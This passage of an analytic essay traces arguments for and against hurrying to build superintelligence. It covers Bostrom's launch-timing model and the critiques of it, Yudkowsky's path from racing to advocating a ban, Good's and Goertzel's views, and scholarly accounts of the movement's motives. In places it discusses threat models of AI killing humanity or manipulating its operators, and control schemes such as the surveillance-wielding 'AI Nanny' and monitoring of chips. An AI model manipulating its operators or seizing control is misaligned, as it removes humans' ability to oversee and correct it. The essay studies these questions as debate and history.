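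Bostrom also let developers test the system and decide as the results came in. In his model, a system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. Such tests expose a very dangerous system, but he admits that they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Several of his scenarios end in a launch with a risk in that range.

A pause of 1.3 years also requires rivals to wait. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer giving up some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any lead is currently "a small number of months". Although a company can follow the first half of his advice alone, the second half would probably require an agreement with competitors or government action.

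### Whether living people care only about themselves

When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, its moral assumptions drew much of the criticism. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could include these wishes, but Bostrom's calculation leaves most of them out.

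Bostrom replied that he did not claim the person-affecting view was correct, and that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but pointed out that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He had suggested in the paper that the two might roughly cancel out. That may be true of concern for living relatives, but it leaves out the wish that humanity should continue, which has no obvious counterpart favouring an earlier launch.

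Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, thought the paper did not state its assumptions prominently enough, because it describes surgery as the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only if future generations do not matter. He also objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that the title already specified "existing people", and that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. Habryka replied that existing people do care about the future, and that caring less about later generations is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

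Another commenter doubted that this concern is strong, citing a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the simplest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But even a weak concern changes the result. The commenter who found the misprint supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, expected life drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch moves from eight months away to eleven years away. With the actual death rate in place of 2.5%, a delay of about this length would require little or no such sacrifice.

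### Longer lives without superintelligence

The mortality argument also assumes that people now alive have little hope of a much longer life unless somebody builds a superintelligence. One commenter thought it a serious omission that Bostrom never estimated the chance that medicine would extend lives over the next twenty to forty years. Another replied that the paper does model a fall in death rates before the superintelligence is launched. Both were right, because the paper calculates what would follow from such a fall but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

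Bostrom writes that the effect could be large. If people became confident that medicine would soon reduce age-related decline by 90%, he says, it might make sense to wait fifty years, because fewer people would die in that time than now die in ten years. The breakthrough need not have happened yet, since people who are confident it is coming already expect to live longer. He doubts that it will come quickly, because progress has been slow and new treatments take years of trials before they reach most of the world. But he agrees that work on longevity would make it reasonable to build superintelligence later. The medicine that Freitas and de Grey had wanted would therefore have a further advantage, because fewer people would die while superintelligence was delayed.

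Other commenters proposed preserving the dead by freezing or chemical fixation, so that a later and safer superintelligence could revive them. If this worked, few of the people who chose it would lose their chance of a long life because of a year's delay. Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. It is a little odd to accept a 20% risk of killing everyone for the sake of the dying when so few of them are willing to try something that endangers nobody else. This comparison is fair only for those who believe that revival is possible.

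### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models can also represent the expected share of humanity killed by a launch. A commenter pointed out that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is barely worth taking for 1,400-year lives, then so is a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% those lives. Most people would find that plan monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse than the plan, because the plan leaves 240 million people to carry on.

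Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises and does not make a 97% risk "acceptable". He also thought that killing people chosen by lottery might be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the same number died, and that many people object to the unequal outcomes of a lottery. The commenter answered that the problem remains in the later models at lower risks. For example, if a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, it is best to launch when the risk is still 32%, and the equivalent lottery would kill almost a third of humanity.

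A comparison with surgery helps explain why the plan seems so much worse. If a hundred patients each choose an operation that kills 32% of patients, about 32 will die and 68 will benefit. Nobody calls this a plan to sacrifice 32 people for the other 68, because each patient accepted the risk for their own sake. If a surgeon operated on all hundred without asking, the numbers would be the same, but the surgeon would be committing a crime. Launching a superintelligence without asking anyone resembles the second case, whether it is certain to kill a third of humanity or has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

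In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives lack of consent as one of his main objections. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks the builders should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects most people to refuse. He thinks that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question bizarre. If Bostrom's defenders replied that people misunderstand their own interests, Häggström would call this paternalism, which he rejects when it involves a 95% chance that everyone dies.

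Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from Kulveit. He wrote that a patient makes the final decision, but somebody can still work out the risks to help him decide, and the same analysis is useful whoever ought to decide about AI. He added that the actual decision would probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that the surgery analogy cannot justify a launch, because dangerous surgery requires the patient's agreement as well as an improvement in his life expectancy.

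### The death toll in the dispute over slowing AI

Bostrom wrote that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the decision to consider only living people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions readers will draw. Häggström thinks a philosopher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially as the companion study of future generations may come too late. Bostrom concedes in his introduction to the post that he might never write that study.

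Häggström fears that the paper will influence people with the power to act on it. He names Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and worries that Bostrom's calculations will encourage him. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes many ways AI could go wrong, but still treats further progress as the only way forward and ends with the words "We have no time to lose."

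Some readers did take the paper as an argument against a pause. One commenter on Bostrom's post praised it for breaking a taboo by saying that a pause in AI development would probably do grave harm to billions of living people because it would delay medical progress. The commenter used the death toll to ask people not to stop others from building AI, whereas Yudkowsky had used it to ask people to help build it.

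About 31 million people die every six months. If a superintelligence launched today had an 80% chance of success, a six-month pause would save more living people than it lost if it raised that chance by more than 0.3 percentage points. Bostrom recommends a pause of 1.3 years, during which about 80 million people would die, because he expects the gain in safety to outweigh those deaths. To judge whether a pause is too long, people on both sides would therefore have to estimate how much safer it would make the launch, as well as how many people would die during it.

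Bostrom also lists ways a pause could fail to make anyone safer. Work could move to secret military programmes or less cooperative countries. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously fast afterwards. A world authority strong enough to enforce a ban could become tyrannical, or the ban could become permanent because the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. A critic in the comments replied that most of these describe badly designed pauses. The critic argued that a proper pause would cover hardware and algorithms too, and that governments could control large data centres as they control nuclear material.

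The critic is right that these dangers justify forgoing a pause only if they are likely enough to outweigh its benefit. But many of them also threaten the late pause that Bostrom recommends. Governments would have to agree on it within months, just when each had the most to gain by breaking the agreement. Agreeing would be easier if they had already begun to prepare.

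## How participants and scholars later explained the urgency

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI within ten years, and by 2025 he wanted a worldwide ban on building anything like it. He explained the first part of this change in a series of blog posts in September 2008 that treat his younger self as a separate person called "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001". Good also came to doubt his own call for haste, while Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher from the same circle as Yudkowsky, still wanted AI early. Outsiders who studied them looked for causes the participants had mostly not mentioned, such as religious habits of thought and the fear of death.

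### What Yudkowsky gave up, and when

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky traces his haste to *A Step Farther Out*, a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that he read at age nine. From it he learned to see history as a long fight between the engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines. Anyone who said technology had risks as well as benefits seemed to him to be seeking applause or plotting to regulate it out of existence, and slowing down would have felt like joining them.

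He first doubted this view in 1997 or 1998, when others on his side claimed that nanotechnology would be easy to manage. While arguing against them he noticed, apparently for the first time, that all intelligent life on Earth was at risk. Until then he had believed that the future was secure, even if individual people might die along the way. He decided that humanity had to build AI before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to follow his existing plan, and he did not reexamine the conclusions he had reached under his earlier belief.

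By this account, the deadline argument did not cause the haste. The surviving messages support him. He called for the fastest possible Singularity in 1996 without mentioning nanotechnology, and was writing about nanotechnological war by August 1997. This doesn't refute the argument, because people often find good arguments for things they already want to do. But it may explain why he worked out its dates so roughly, since he would have hurried whatever the dates were.

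Yudkowsky's belief that a superintelligence would be ethical lasted longer. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he says he had thought of "should" as a force that would bind any mind that discovered it. He had never noticed that he was also assuming that whatever could compel every possible mind must be what humans mean by "right". Moral internalism is the philosophical view that anyone who knows what is right is thereby moved to do it. The economist Caplan (2016) responded to a list of Yudkowsky's basic claims about AI, the first of which included the statement that moral internalism is false. Caplan found some of the wording too technical to judge, but agreed that AIs would not be "automatically nice".

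Yudkowsky began to abandon the belief in 2000 because of what looked like a small flaw. As he tells it in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he thought that if life had no meaning, an AI would do nothing wrong by killing everyone. Then it occurred to him that some people would still prefer to live, and so would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival one. This contradicted his belief that nobody could have a justified conflict of interest over the Singularity. One such person was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the new Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky decided to add a fallback morality to the design. He says that other AI developers later told him they were ignoring the problem because of the urgency of beating human extinction. He could have used the same excuse, but he liked his theories to be complete and did not yet know how hard this repair would be.

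The fallback let him change his mind slowly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalls that he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong about morality, and later a 20% chance. Each doubt was small enough that he could adjust his reasons without giving up the project. In 2001 he still felt that time was running out and wanted the Institute to start programming as soon as it had enough money.

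He stopped in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised that, to the extent they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. He concluded that he had to say he was not ready to write code and did not know how to build such a machine safely. He found this hard partly because other researchers respected people who had a program, or who at least needed only money to start one.

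### Where the memories and the documents differ

Yudkowsky warned his readers that he did not trust his reconstruction of these events, and asked them not to make him reread his old writings because it was too painful. The posts are therefore recollections, written six to eleven years after the events. They now call the Institute by a name it took only in 2013, so someone has revised them since. They agree with the documents on the order of events but differ on some details.

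The largest difference concerns the danger from AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that his early strategies had assumed that progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". But in September 1998 he had written that he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the entire human race as the only reward for his work. When he compares his younger self to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt because death seems unreal, he therefore describes only part of the mistake. As the 2008 posts also recount, he had thought about human extinction and argued himself into finding it acceptable.

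He also remembered that in 2001 he still believed in sharing all his research and saw secrecy as a mark of the wrong side. Yet in September 2000 he had already dropped open development in favour of a private team. He said this was because he had lowered his estimate of the resources needed, and did not mention danger.

The Institute's founder remembered adding friendliness to the project as a backup for an unlikely case. In October 2000, however, the Institute told the public on its web page that it would not exist unless its design would produce a friendly mind. Both may be true. He could have thought of friendliness as a minor repair and still had to promise it to supporters who did not want to die, and his worry about Atkins makes this likely. But someone who read only the web page would think the Institute began with a concern for safety, while its founder remembered beginning with a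 wish for speed.

### Why a race no longer justified speed

Yudkowsky stopped hurrying without concluding that nanotechnology was harmless or far away, or that delay no longer killed people. In 2008 he still called nanotechnology a potential cause of extinction. He also cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes between 20,000 and 120,000. He mentioned the usual counterexample, thalidomide, which caused about 10,000 malformed births worldwide but only 17 in the United States, and still thought the regulators had been too cautious overall.

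Yudkowsky had changed his estimate of what a hurried AI would do. Suppose that humanity has a 30% chance of surviving nanotechnology without AI. Launching an AI first is a good choice if it has a 50% chance of being benevolent and a terrible one if it has a 1% chance. Yudkowsky gave no figures, but he had moved from something like the 50% estimate to something like the 1% estimate. Vladimir Nesov, a reader, made this point in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, writing that outrunning other dangers matters only for someone who can offer a better outcome.

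Yudkowsky had also argued that if he stopped to work on safety, less careful projects would finish first. He now thought that people who said this were afraid of losing to a rival, while killing six billion people did not seem real to them. The difficulty of building a safe superintelligence does not depend on how good the competitors are, so even the best project in the world could fail. He concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

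This rule is stricter than his argument requires. Someone who suspects a minefield ahead can usually stay where he is, but according to the deadline argument, staying put would soon be disastrous for humanity too. If so, a launch with a substantial chance of success could be right even if nobody knew it was safe. The rule makes sense only if a launch without that knowledge would almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky believed it would, because he thought safe designs were a tiny fraction of all possible ones.

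Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that anyone who solved safety before designing an AI would miss important things and would probably not be first, in which case their work was unlikely to affect humanity's future. Yudkowsky answered that safety was not a separate part to add later, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". This is a reason to work on safety and design together, but it does not show that careful people would finish before careless ones. Carl Shulman, another commenter, granted that it can be right to drop some precautions to beat a more reckless rival. He thought the reasoning went wrong when people applied it with bias, as someone who wants to go fast is likely to do.

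### From building AI to banning it

The Institute still aimed to create a friendly AI after 2002, but it stopped expecting to write one soon and turned to theory. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a commenter quoted under the 2008 post, Yudkowsky said he would like to see somebody work on enhancing human intelligence, and offered his own ideas if anyone would spend at least $100 million a year on it. He was working on AI because nobody was paying for such work and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The urgency in the message came from the falling price of computing, which would let less careful people build an AI. Nobody knows whether he wrote the message before or after he changed his mind that winter.

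The deadline argument therefore survived in another form, in which a solution to AI safety had to arrive before AI, rather than AI before nanotechnology. In a 2016 Scientific American interview with the journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky still spoke of "an unknown deadline" and thought that no law could delay AI for long. He had written in 2008 that his early opinions about the government's inability to do anything sensible about AI still seemed mostly true.

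Yudkowsky's opinion of laws was the last part of the original plan to change. The Institute, by then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lost confidence that its research would succeed in time. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems, and in early 2024 the Institute announced that it would prioritize public communication and policy over research. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares proposed that an international authority monitor anyone who owned more than a very small number of advanced chips, perhaps eight of the best available in 2024. They also wanted to stop people from publishing more efficient methods, since these would let a developer succeed with fewer chips. In 2000 Yudkowsky had planned to move his project to Australia or China if the United States banned it, but the treaty he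 wanted in 2025 was meant to prevent developers from avoiding a ban by moving to another country.

He had once told people who hoped to restrain nanotechnology that the task was hopeless. He could defend judging AI differently by pointing out that nanomachines would reproduce, whereas the most advanced chips come from a few enormous factories. That makes a ban on AI more like controlling nuclear material, which he had always thought easier. But the same was true in 2016, when he thought no law would work for long. He seems to have changed his mind mainly because the alternatives now looked worse to him.

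Some critics cite Yudkowsky's early record as a reason to doubt his later warnings. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post, the researcher Ben Garfinkel included Yudkowsky's failed forecast of extinction through nanotechnology among his reasons for not relying on Yudkowsky's judgement. Readers' replies persuaded Garfinkel to qualify or drop another of his examples, but he stood by his other main points. Yudkowsky tells people to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of somebody else with the same name. This is fair for his early opinions about AI, because he has publicly rejected them. It is a weaker answer to Garfinkel, who questioned how much to trust someone who had been very confident about an approaching catastrophe and had been wrong.

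### Good's note of 1998

There is much less evidence that Good changed his mind. In 1998, at 82, he received an award from the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, and submitted a short biography, playfully in the third person. After quoting his old sentence about the survival of man, he wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared humans to lemmings.

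Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of about thirty years. Before she looked for it, she had told Barrat from memory that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Her recollection matches the document, but both come from her, and both reached the public through Barrat, who was writing a book about the dangers of AI. There is no sign that either of them invented anything, and the note is consistent with Good's worry in 1970 about machines that would manipulate their operators. It is good evidence of what he suspected late in life, but "suspects" is his own word, and he gave only one reason.

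If the danger Good had in mind in 1965 was the Cold War, as seems likely, he wanted the machine because rival nations might destroy each other. In 1998 he still expected such machines, but he thought the same kind of rivalry would prevent anybody from controlling them. His timeline had also been too optimistic. The science journalist Adam Becker notes in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, that in 1962 Good thought a machine able to design its own successors was likely by 1978. Good put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

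Barrat also suggests that Good's hopefulness came from the war. Machines had helped to break German codes and save Britain, so Good may have expected a better machine to save the world again. Good's own explanation, given in a 1996 interview, was technical. He said he had written the paper after studying artificial neural networks, one of which IBM had asked him to evaluate in 1960. The two explanations are compatible, since the networks may have persuaded him that such a machine was possible and the war that it would be useful.

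### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, but he rejected its conclusion that building advanced AI without a proof of safety would very probably kill everyone. In a 2010 blog post, he called this the Institute's "Scary Idea" and complained that nobody there had written down a rigorous argument for it. He expected researchers to learn how to make AI safe by building and observing early systems. When Yudkowsky presented his new approach in 2008 as something almost nobody else was doing, Goertzel replied in the comments that it was simply theoretical AI research, which many academics already did.

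In a 2012 paper with Joel Pitt, Goertzel also gave a reason for starting early that was unrelated to nanotechnology. They argued that because computers and programming tools keep improving, the same ideas would lead to slower progress then than ten or twenty years later. Serious work on AI should begin while hardware is still weak, so that people have more time to react. This assumes that early work would not attract money that makes hardware improve faster.

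Goertzel considered the dangers of other technologies separately, in a paper published the same year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He proposed an "AI Nanny", only somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would prevent people from destroying themselves with nanotechnology, engineered diseases or a more powerful AI. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything a large majority of people would oppose. It would also help abolish disease and involuntary death. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

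If a limited machine like the Nanny could stop a nanowar and keep people alive, neither the deadline nor the daily deaths would be a reason to hurry towards the Singularity, and researchers would have two centuries to make an unlimited machine safe. Both old arguments for speed would instead support building the Nanny quickly. But its builders would have to give a machine cleverer than themselves goals that it would neither misread nor abandon, which is much of the problem that Yudkowsky thought nobody could yet solve. They would also be giving it control of the world, which an ordinary AI with a mistake in its goals would first have to gain.

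### Religious patterns and the fear of death

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the fullest religious interpretation in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He read popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and other researchers, spent time with the roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, and studied residents of the online world Second Life. In the books he found a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, in which the present world is hopelessly flawed, a new one is coming soon, and the faithful will enter it in purified bodies. Geraci argued that such promises also bring the people who make them prestige and research money, and a promise about the near future does this better than one about a thousand years from now.

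Some of the early messages fit Geraci's account closely. Yudkowsky ended his September 1998 post with humanity waking from its dream, the shattering of Maya (in Hindu thought, the illusion that hides reality) and a programmer looking out at the "Final Dawn". The part about prestige fits Yudkowsky less well, since he hoped in 2000 that politicians and the public would take little notice of the project. But he later recalled that researchers lost status by admitting they were not ready, which supports Geraci because it describes a field that rewarded people who promised results.

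James Hughes, a sociologist and prominent transhumanist, also compared writings about the Singularity with religious movements in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Some Christians have believed that the world will get worse until God suddenly intervenes, and others that human effort will gradually bring about a perfect age. Hughes thought that either kind of expectation could move people to useful action but could also make them too hopeful, too fearful or too passive. The deadline argument combines the two, since it holds that catastrophe is almost certain if nothing is done but that a small group's work can bring salvation instead. Hughes wanted people to notice such patterns so that they could judge the risks better, and he did not consider the patterns a reason to dismiss the risks.

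Other scholars emphasised death. In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined claims by Kurzweil, Moravec and others that people could live forever as software. She compared these claims with religious belief in resurrection and linked their appeal to how people cope with the fear of dying. The comparison also raises a problem for the claims, because a computer that can run one copy of a dead person's mind can run two, and they cannot both be the same person. The copies might be new people who merely remember the dead person's life.

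Becker relies on published interviews for a more personal explanation. Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 57, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's belongings and plans to have an AI recreate him from them, DNA and people's memories. He refused to speak to Becker for the book, but he had told a magazine that his strongest experience of death was as a tragedy. This is good evidence of why he cares about the Singularity but weaker evidence of why anyone should hurry, because he regards it as the inevitable result of a trend and has even given its date.

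The fear of death also explains the mortality argument, that speed would save people now alive, better than it explains the other argument for speed. It fits less well with what the young Yudkowsky said about himself. He wrote in 1998 that he was prepared to die, and said in 1999 that he would accept a wait of ten thousand years if humanity were safe. He may have been mistaken about his own motives, but the theory is hard to test if a wish to live and a willingness to die are both taken as signs of the same fear.

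### Whether the motives matter

People who heard such explanations often called them personal attacks. Dale Carrico, who teaches rhetoric, had likened the futurists' promises of superintelligence, superhuman powers and limitless abundance to God's omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness. In *Democracy at the Transhumapalooza* (2007), he reports that futurists kept accusing him of name-calling and "ad hominem attack", and that one threatened him with a lawyer.

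Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that it is false. A person may believe in a coming disaster because he grew up expecting the end of the world, and the disaster may still come. The wish to live longer has motivated a great deal of successful medical research. Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil was promising to achieve "the dreams of the ancient religions", but his objection was that the promises were unlikely to come true soon. Becker also separates Kurzweil's motives from the merits of his forecast. After describing Kurzweil's grief, he argues that exponential trends end, and cites economists who found that by 2014 it took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip.

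An author's motives matter when an argument depends on his judgement. Yudkowsky didn't explain his dates for AI and uploading, so readers had little besides his reliability to judge them by. He later said that he had wanted to hurry before he had the argument for it, which is a good reason to trust those dates less. But it is no reason to doubt his calculation that an AI finished in 2020 would be too late for a war in 2015.

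Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, disagree most sharply with the participants' own accounts. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, they used published writings, old mailing-list posts and the flow of money between organisations to trace connections between transhumanism, Extropianism, the Singularity movement, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited resources) and several related schools of thought. They argued that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics about improving the human race, and that the race to build general AI comes from their shared hope of a technological utopia. In their view, those who warn of extinction and those who promise paradise belong to the same tradition. Becker adds that the hope is partly political, because a benevolent superintelligence would turn every quarrel about power and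 money into a programming problem.

Yudkowsky describes a break in 2002 where Gebru and Torres see continuity. He is right about policy, since he now wants to outlaw the research, not speed it up. But he never stopped believing that superintelligence would decide everything, and he and Soares seem to want one eventually. His warnings also helped attract people to the field. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, partly by helping DeepMind find funding and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky's memories could not have shown this, because it concerns what other people did with his ideas. His account is still needed to explain his motives, since records of meetings and funding could not have shown that he first took the safety problem seriously because he did not want to deceive Brian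 Atkins.
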